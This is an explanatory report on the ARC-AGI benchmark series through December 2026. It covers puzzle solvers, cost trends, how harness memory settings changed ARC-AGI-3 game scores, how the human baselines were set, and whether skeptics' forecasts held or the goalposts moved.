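CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, takes the idea furthest. Its network has 76,000 parameters, starts from random values for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. Training minimizes the length of a description of the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a rule that compresses the examples well is probably right. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low, but no other puzzle could have contaminated the training.

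A program with no neural network can now beat most of these networks. Case and Danger describe the program, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot searches for short programs using hand-written hints about where to look. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in 30 seconds of ordinary processor time each, for $0.000035. So ARC-AGI-2 made search much harder, but search can still solve some of the tasks.

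Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They present this as evidence that the two approaches work better together, but the gain may be small. In Nguyen and Trinh's tests, the released NVARC model alone averaged 28.96%, and repeated runs of the same system typically differed from their average by about 2 points.

### Does it take huge spending?

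High scores on ARC-AGI-1 have become far cheaper since December 2024, when it was reasonable to object that only enormous spending could beat ARC. ARC Prize now estimates that o3-preview cost $4,560 a task when it scored 87.5%. In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 89.0% on the same version for 2 cents a task, about 228,000 times less. Even at $8 per million tokens, the later price of the released o3, o3-preview would have cost about 23,000 times as much as DeepSeek's model.

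People now cost more than AI models on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's payments to its testers come to as much as $14 for each grid they solved. DeepSeek's model solved 61.4% of the tasks, a little below the human averages, for 4 cents each. GPT-5.5 scored above those averages for under $2 per task.

These prices leave out most of the cost of training. The open model that Frieder compressed was expensive to create, and the competition's $50 budget doesn't include any of that expense. This version of the objection applies less to the small networks, because they are trained from scratch. But the best of those described here scored 35.69%, so they show that a middling score is cheap even when all training is included, but not that a score of 90% is.

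### How general are the winning systems?

A general problem solver could do well on ARC, but so could a system that can do little else. TRM and its relatives only transform grids. Nguyen and Trinh chose which experts to keep based partly on which ones the model used for ARC training puzzles and which it needed for writing programs. The experts they removed may well matter for other work. Frieder entered both 2026 competitions with the same open model but had to build a separate procedure for each.

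The puzzles also suit refinement loops unusually well because their examples provide a way to check each attempt. Berman had pointed out in 2024 that many other problems lack such a check. ARC Prize concluded from the 2025 results that AI could reliably automate tasks that have one, as long as the underlying model knows enough about the subject.

High scores may also partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize matched the public and hidden sets so closely that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. Public scores are therefore a good guide to hidden ones, but the public puzzles are also good practice for the hidden test. ARC Prize had already suspected overfitting because Gemini 3 used ARC's color code.

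One of Nguyen and Trinh's experiments suggests that the kind of practice matters more than the amount. They wrote software that generated 12,000 distinct rules and almost 96,000 puzzles, then trained NVARC's model further on the puzzles. Training on just 1,920 real ARC tasks had raised the model's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and none of the models trained on the artificial puzzles did better. If the model had needed more general practice in finding rules, the artificial puzzles should have helped. But they looked quite different from real ones. The output grid had the same dimensions as the input in only 10% of the artificial pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. NVARC's model had also already trained on millions of artificial examples, so it may have had little to gain from more.

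Contestants can tune a system to the hidden tasks as well. Nguyen and Trinh alone report 189 runs on the semi-private set, and each returned a score that could guide their next change. Such tuning is less of a concern for Chen's 91.25% because private scores stayed hidden until the competition closed.

The commercial models' scores are better evidence of generality in one respect, since companies sell the same models for programming, writing and other tasks. Claude Opus 5, which scored 90.4%, retains abilities that ARC doesn't require. But its developer, Anthropic, chose its training data, and the score doesn't show how much of that data resembled the puzzles.

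## Did AI systems beat ARC-AGI-3, or did the software around them?

AI models made most of the gains themselves, but they needed software that let them remember more to reach a near-perfect score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games through the plain interface that ARC Prize gives every model. It scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The best models had scored below 1% that spring.

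The harness, the software that feeds a model its tasks, also controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. This matters little on a grid puzzle, because the model receives the whole puzzle at once and then answers. But a game can take hundreds of moves, and a model that can't remember why it made the last one will struggle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

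Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The prompt for AI models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covered only how to submit a move and what would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game called cd82, in which one key turns a container, another pours paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. A new player has to discover all of this by pressing keys and watching the grid.

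ARC Prize set up a small studio to make the games. Its developers avoided letters, digits, pictures of real objects, conventions such as green for "go", and anything close to an existing video game. To check that two games were really different, they tested whether one program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. They also let a program make a million random moves and required that it never beat a level beyond the introductory one.

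The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practicing on the public set should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2.

### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on action efficiency, or how few moves the player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. A player can learn about a game only by making moves, so the number of moves is a reasonable measure of how much experience the player needed. Chollet's 2019 definition called for a measure of this kind. Thinking between moves does not lower the score, however long it takes or however much it costs.

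If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI finishes it in *a* moves, the paper gives the level score as

**min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)<sup>2</sup>**

and an unfinished level scores zero. In an example from ARC Prize, the baseline is 10 moves. An AI that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores (10 ÷ 20)<sup>2</sup> = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap stops a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play elsewhere. (The formula as printed allows a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

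The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. If an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. The game score also can't exceed the finished levels' share of the weights, here 10 ÷ 15. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

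Finishing only the early levels adds very little to a game's score. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first of seven levels in a game called ka59 in 37 moves and scored 2.04% for the game. The first level carries only 1/28 of the weight, so this implies a level score of about 57% and a baseline of about 28 moves. If the scoring didn't square the ratio of baseline moves to moves taken, the game score would have been 2.7%. A simple count of finished levels would have given 14%.

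To save money, ARC Prize ends a run once a model has used five times the baseline on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would be worth only 4%. But a model that is slow to solve one level also loses the chance to play the later ones, which carry more weight.

### Who set the human baseline?

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, but found that it depended too much on luck.

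The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game. Most people can't solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts on the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

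momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing a measure to get a striking result. The criticism is fair on the human side, since people who fail a level don't affect its baseline. The formula also makes weak play look very weak. A model would score about 0.5% if it finished only the first level of every six-level game, using three times as many moves as people. It would get the same score by matching people on that level in one game out of ten. But either record is still far worse than that of the human testers, who finished whole games 42% of the time.

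### Why the models of early 2026 failed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and Grok-4.20 (0.10%). The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize went through 160 of these two models' replays, along with the reasoning behind the moves. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents look for where the models departed from it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common failures:

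- **Seeing what a move does but not what it is for.** In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two to copy the pattern.
- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, and the models also saw Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong in games that only looked a little like them.
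- **Finishing a level without understanding it.** In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click teleported its character. The first level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second required it to match shapes and push them, but it went on clicking on targets.

The two models had similar scores but different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, where movements are mirrored, it named the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The normal test didn't return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the evidence on it comes from a special run in which ARC Prize prompted it to explain itself.

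### Reasoning lost between moves

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%, and about two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize only had time to test Opus 5 at its high setting, not its maximum. Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten, bringing the total to six of 25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

OpenAI thought 7.8% was suspiciously low for a model that had solved an old open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its staff looked at the replays and found two problems in the harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves with brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 frames, even at one character per cell.

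This also suggests another explanation for GPT-5.5's failures. A model that has to work out the game again on every move will probably drift from one theory to the next, as GPT-5.5 did. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model held on to its wrong theories.

OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning throughout the game. The other, called compaction, summarizes earlier parts of the conversation when it gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The higher score is still below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

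The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden ones. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the hidden ones. At that ratio, 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the hidden games, which is below Opus 5's score.

### The case for a plain interface

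ARC Prize chose a minimal harness because it wanted to test general systems that nobody had prepared for these games, much like a person walking into its testing center for the first time. A harness can contain a lot of its designer's intelligence. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Using the same interface for every company's model also makes them easier to compare.

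*ARC-AGI-3* reports that before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that success with an engineered harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

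That conclusion is too strong for this example. The three games the paper names are ls20, ft09 and vc33, so tr87 was apparently new to the researchers too. If so, the harness worked on one unseen game and failed on another. People also found bp35 much harder than tr87. It had the lowest human success rate of any public game, while half of those who tried tr87 solved it. The example does show that the model could read the grid and use the interface, since it played tr87 almost perfectly with the harness.

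Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder, he thought it fair to use general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3, but he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Companies' settings differ, which makes comparisons less even, but he considered that acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

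### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two setups. In the standard harness, the model chose which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" kept the model's hidden reasoning and used compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost per game, standard harness | Cost per game, provider adapter |
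|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |

The adapter runs cost less at every setting, probably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things. They still cost far more than the human testers, whom ARC Prize paid roughly $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus for each game solved.

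With reasoning effort set to none, the adapter still raised the score by 61 points. That setting should leave little or no hidden reasoning to keep, so most of the gain presumably came from preserving the rest of the conversation. Oddly, the model also did better in the standard column with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness does carry forward.

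At higher settings, GPT-6 Astra made good use of its notes. In s5i5, a game about adjusting the lengths of colored mechanisms, it invented a shorthand for notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colors. It also recorded each control's location and effect.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses, and the like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. ARC Prize decided to report and label both kinds of score on its leaderboard. But ARC Prize's *Results* gives a single figure for each model, apparently the higher one, so readers can still easily make the same mistake.

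### From under 1% to 81%

The standard scores for the last three models in this table come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 1.5%. ARC Prize's results list has only one score for Claude Fable 5.2, which the table shows as an adapter score because it presumably comes from an adapter run.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
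|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | before July | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize changed the standard harness slightly around the time of Opus 4.8, rewording the prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry information forward. That may have helped later models a little, but it can hardly explain a rise from 0.5% to 81.2%.

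The order of the leading models is less certain. With only 55 games, a score of 70% or 80% can have a standard error of 5 or 6 points, so Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra could be partly luck. Which company leads also depends on the harness.

Some models that do well on grid puzzles do very poorly on the games. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek's October model at 78.1% and 5.81%. GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier scored 92.5% and 7.78%. OpenAI's experiment suggests that better memory settings would raise such scores, though nobody knows by how much for Inkling 2 Small or DeepSeek's model.

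### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's staff had expected that even when an AI could solve a game, it would need much more exploration than a person. They now describe the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

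This is strong evidence against blind trial and error. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 preview contest used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the picture, and it explored as much as it could to find a solution by chance. It scored 12.58% on the three hidden games. Every failed experiment uses up moves, so a system that works this way can't get close to 100%.

A model can still search without making moves, once it knows enough of the rules to predict what each move will do. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. People had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint work of the model and its software.

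Even without those tools, the comparison with people is weaker because the testers had a reason to play quickly but none to save moves. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, and their median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A model can take any amount of time before each move without losing points. The result therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra needed less experience of each game than a typical successful player did, but not how few moves people would need if they were trying to save them.

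The move count also leaves out what the model learned in training. Because the test games are hidden, a model can't replay known solutions, but it could still have practiced on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* had warned that developers could generate such games in bulk, and a near-perfect score cannot show whether any did.

### Systems built for these games

Outside teams have also used harnesses to get very high scores on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.3% on the same games in the standard harness. Schema scored about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

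These scores are inflated because the team could study the public games while building Schema. It also reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. The Next Web reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. It doesn't say which games Nvidia used, but outsiders normally test commercial models on the public ones. If Nvidia did too, 30.2% is the wrong baseline, because Opus 5 earned that score on hidden games.

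A harness with memory and tools was not enough by itself to beat ARC-AGI-3 this spring. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists a version of the OpenClaw agent software that ARC Prize had adapted to the games, with memory and the ability to run code. In May it scored only 5.2%, even on the public games.

The offline competition is a better test of purpose-built systems because it uses hidden games. Tufa Labs came first in 2026 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. One of its members, Dries Smit, had won the preview contest. Yi-Chia Chen, who won the ARC-AGI-2 competition, came second. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The first prize for papers went to Alexis Fox and colleagues for a method that stores the full game history and lets the model search it with code. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness.

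Frieder scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with the same compressed open model he used for ARC-AGI-2. This time the system ran on one graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents try a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, so the information is still available when the conversation becomes too long for the model to read. The system does not train the model on the test games.

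A small offline system therefore came within six points of the best standard score of any commercial model. Frieder's agents had files, code and a procedure designed for these games, while the commercial models had only their notes. The result shows how much good software can add to an open model, but it provides little evidence of how that model would cope with a task nobody had prepared it for.

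### Which score answers which question?

| Question | Score to use | Best result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How do different companies' models compare through the same minimal interface? | Standard harness, hidden games | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| How well can a model play with the memory features its developer offers? | Provider adapter, hidden games | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| How well can a team do offline with software built for these games? | Competition, private games | 72.56%, Tufa Labs |

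A score on the public games answers none of these questions reliably, since a recording of human moves can reach 100%.

The adapter score is the fairer one to compare with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking on the previous move. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the task. That skill is reasonable to measure, but ARC Prize never asked its human testers to use it.

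The adapter also contains no strategy for the games, and any developer can use the features it relies on. Those features helped an earlier model much less. GPT-5.6 Sol had both settings in July and scored 38.3% on the easier public games. Less than six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ones.

The distinction between a model and its harness may not last. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that companies would build the best general harness ideas into their own services, and cited chain of thought as a precedent. Chain of thought began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. Retained reasoning and compaction were already standard features of OpenAI's products when ARC Prize first tested GPT-6 Astra.

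## What did skeptics and AI safety researchers conclude, and did the goalposts move?

Chollet changed his mind more than the other skeptics. He had argued that language models could not deal with unfamiliar problems. After December 2024 he accepted that o3-preview could, though he denied that it was AGI. Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell thought the scores did not settle the main questions.

As AI systems beat each version of the test, ARC Prize released a harder one. This mostly wasn't moving the goalposts, because Chollet had been working on the second version for years and had never claimed that passing the first would mean AGI. The charge is stronger against the name "ARC-AGI", and perhaps against the plan for a fourth version.

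### Why a skeptic's test carried weight

Neither selective advertising by a company nor a lenient test written by an enthusiast explains o3-preview's score. Chollet designed the test to expose the weakness he saw in systems of this general kind, and in 2024 he told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents that remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models. When Chollet called OpenAI's result a breakthrough, he was conceding a point to a company he had criticized.

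Chollet was not completely independent of OpenAI by then. ARC Prize had helped present the scores, and it said in its report that it would work with OpenAI and others on future benchmarks. Having a skeptic design a test also protects it only against leniency. Chollet could still be wrong about which puzzles required intelligence, and he was wrong about many of them, since the search programs of 2020 together solved about half of the private set.

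How much the result should have changed someone's mind depends on what they already believed. Suppose a person gives even odds to the view that systems like o3 can't adapt to new problems, and thinks a score above 75% would be ten times as likely if that view were false. The score should cut their confidence in the view from 50% to about 9%. Someone who started at 10% would drop to about 1%, a much smaller change. Someone who thinks that practice on 300 ARC puzzles could produce the score without any real adaptation might consider it only 1.25 times as likely if the view were false, and would go from 50% to 44%. Much of the disagreement in December 2024 was about how much more likely the score would be if the view were false.

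### Who changed their forecasts

Some people on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, had expected models to beat the test. In *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away*, a discussion of his interview with Patel, one commenter guessed that ARC "will fall soon" because models were improving so quickly at math and programming. The commenter also thought the test required a model that could see, and that the main obstacle was a shortage of visual puzzles to train on. The forecast was right, but o3-preview read the grids as text, so the commenter was wrong that the test required vision.

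Zvi Mowshowitz thought o3 was almost certainly not AGI, but he took its results on ARC and other tests as a reason to treat AI risk more urgently. Toby Ord, who has also written about AI risk, called the 1,024-sample run preposterous and said his ten-year-old could solve these puzzles in about four minutes. He granted that the score was something, "but not how intelligence solves the puzzle". His criticism fits the larger run but not the cheaper one.

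Mitchell called the performance "quite amazing" in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, but asked whether the model's abstractions would work elsewhere. Her example was a neural network that DeepMind had trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The network got very high scores, but it played dramatically worse when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, so it had probably never learned what a paddle was. Mitchell later helped run the experiments in which models had to give their rules as well as their answers.

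She also listed what the next benchmark should have, and ARC Prize has done only some of it:

- **A larger private set.** She thought 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 has 55 private games.
- **Limits on computation, or separate categories for different budgets.** ARC Prize now publishes a cost with each score and keeps the offline competition separate.
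- **Separate measures of generalization.** She wanted to know how well a system copes with variations on one task, with variations on one concept, and with the same concept in a different domain. ARC Prize's headline scores don't distinguish these.

Marcus had complained in 2024 about how OpenAI presented the result, but he was more generous about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and accepted that it was probably a genuine advance. But he wrote that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task". He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world and to perform best in areas where a computer can check the answer.

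### Was Chollet wrong about language models?

Chollet had said that language models can't combine their stored procedures into new ones. In his report on o3, he wrote that the o series "fixes that", because he thought OpenAI had added a search through possible chains of thought. On this account, the result supported his argument. He called the score a clear confirmation of guided program search, the approach he had been recommending.

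This defense depends on a guess about how o3 worked, and the token counts fit Nathan Lambert's account better. If o3 was a single language model, as Lambert thought, a language model did what Chollet had said language models couldn't do. o3-preview also apparently did it without test-time training, which Chollet had told Patel was what language models had been missing.

A narrower version of his argument has held up better. He wrote that training larger models on more data was not enough, and GPT-4o's score of 5% supports him, at least for models that answer directly. But many readers of his earlier work probably thought he meant something much broader.

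Marcus also found support for his own views in GPT-6 Astra, which many people saw as a defeat for those views. For nearly a decade he has campaigned for symbolic world models, which represent a situation with explicit symbols and rules instead of only the numbers inside a neural network. Astra wrote its notes on the games in a symbolic shorthand, and he called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

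The notes are good evidence that explicit symbols are useful, but weaker evidence that developers need to build symbolic machinery into a model, because ARC Prize describes the notation as something Astra made up as it played. Marcus himself complained that outsiders know little about how the system works. ARC Prize took a position between the two camps when it announced a research summit for October 2026, writing that leading systems are "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic".

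### The case that the goalposts moved

The best evidence for the charge that the goalposts moved is the benchmark's name, which, as Mitchell complained, makes solving the puzzles sound like AGI. Also, when o3-preview passed ARC Prize's 85% target, ARC Prize announced that a harder version was coming.

The publicity for ARC-AGI-3 repeated the problem. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributes the promise in its title to the foundation. If the foundation did promise this, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score should have counted as a warning that AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

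Chollet's descriptions of the first version also became more modest. In 2019 he speculated that a machine that solved ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. After o3, he described ARC-AGI-1 as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence. He wrote that passing it showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but revealed rather little about how intelligent a system was. By spring 2026, Semafor was reporting his view that existing benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning. If he meant to include the first two versions of his own test, that view is hard to reconcile with their design, which was meant to make outside knowledge useless.

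ARC Prize seems to expect to keep releasing new versions. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Mike Knoop, reports a plan for a new version every year through the fifth. At that pace, the fifth would come out in 2028. Knoop announced the plan when the best models were scoring below 1% on the third version.

### The case that they stayed put

On the day of the o3 announcement, Chollet wrote that he and his colleagues had said dozens of times that year that passing ARC-AGI didn't amount to AGI. They had also begun the benchmark's second version by 2022, so it wasn't a response to o3.

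ARC Prize gave a similar warning when the third version came out, saying that saturation, or scores too high to separate the best systems, would not be "proof of achieving AGI". According to Semafor, Chollet told *Fast Company* that rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within six months, and ARC Prize then described Astra in terms close to Chollet's, calling it "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what leading models could do.

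The prize rules did not get stricter as scores rose, either. ARC Prize kept the 85% threshold for ARC-AGI-2 until its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) removed it for that year's contest. Before o3-preview took the test, ARC Prize had already published the conditions that ruled it out.

On balance, ARC Prize replaced the test without changing what it said a pass would mean. Introducing a harder test would be unfair only if passing the first one was supposed to settle whether a system had achieved AGI. ARC Prize's documents said it wouldn't, but the organizers chose a name, ARC-AGI, that suggested it would.

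Some AI executives, by contrast, never set any goalposts. After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it doesn't specify which kind of efficiency counts. Astra had already passed by number of moves. In its report on Astra, ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. Astra's cheapest listed run cost $315 a game, about 470,000 times as much, although that is a retail price and not an energy bill. Chollet had mentioned the brain's low energy use in 2024, so the argument was not new.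 Still, anyone who can choose whether to measure efficiency by moves, money or energy can put off declaring AGI for a long time.

### Can anyone test the end condition?

Chollet gave the series an end point in December 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. A year later, ARC Prize said its method is to keep revising the benchmark as AI improves until no such gap is left.

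Nobody can currently confirm that the condition has been met. A single new puzzle can show that such tasks still exist, but failing to think of one doesn't show that none are possible. ARC Prize could make the claim testable by deciding in advance how much effort to put into the search. For example, it could give several independent teams six months to find tasks that most people solve and the best AI systems fail. If every team found none, that would be good evidence that the condition had been met, though not proof.

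A designer can find puzzles that people solve and AI fails even when the two are equally capable. Suppose both solve 90% of the designer's puzzle ideas and their failures are unrelated. People will solve and the AI will fail 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the ideas. From 1,000 ideas, the designer could pick about 90 puzzles and publish a test on which people score 100% and the AI scores zero. The designer could also pick about 90 others that give the reverse result. To avoid this, a tester would have to use new puzzles made in the same way, without first checking which ones the AI gets wrong.

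The condition also needs a rule about what the AI may use. ARC-AGI-3 was still fairly hard for Astra in the standard harness but easy with the provider adapter. And if physical tasks count, a designer could show that a gap between humans and AI remains just by asking for a shoelace to be tied. Chollet evidently had abstract tasks in mind, but he didn't specify that when he stated the condition.

The time each gap lasts may be a more useful measure. These are the dates on which an AI system first scored about 85% or more:

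| Version | Released | First score of about 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 (o3-preview, 1,024 samples) | 61 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | early 2026 (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | about 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, with the provider adapter) | about 5 months |

In the standard harness, no model had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by early December 2026. Three versions are also too few for a reliable trend, and AI companies paid much more attention to the later ones. But the gaps are getting shorter, and the tests are getting harder to make. Chollet wrote most of the first version himself, while the third needed a studio. If both trends continue, Chollet's condition will come closer to being met, though nobody can say exactly when it will be.

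### Forecasts and outcomes

The skeptics made several predictions that are specific enough to check.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chollet, December 2024: o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with high compute | The released o3 scored 3.0% |
| Chollet, December 2024: a smart person would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training | ARC Prize's testers solved 66% of the grids they tried |
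| Chollet, December 2024: costs would fall quickly enough to compete with human work | Correct |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026: AI would need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve | Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average |
| ARC Prize, December 2025: ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas | Disputed |

The first forecast came true by a wide margin, although the released o3 was not the model Chollet had in mind. The second is hard to judge because the testers were a broad group, and a smart person who concentrates should beat their average. Still, 95% was probably too optimistic for most.

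The forecast about moves was the most serious mistake, because it concerned how much experience a system needs, which is central to Chollet's theory.

Outside commentators also misjudged how long the gap would last. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous" for a model that could do so much else. Within two months, the next OpenAI model scored eight times as high in the same harness.

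### Did progress need new ideas?

Chollet wrote in 2024 that further progress would depend on new ideas, and Knoop repeated this in ARC Prize's review of 2025. This prediction is hard to check, because almost any improvement can be called a new idea afterwards. Chollet counted o3's way of reasoning as one, but if Lambert was right, o3 was mainly a larger version of o1.

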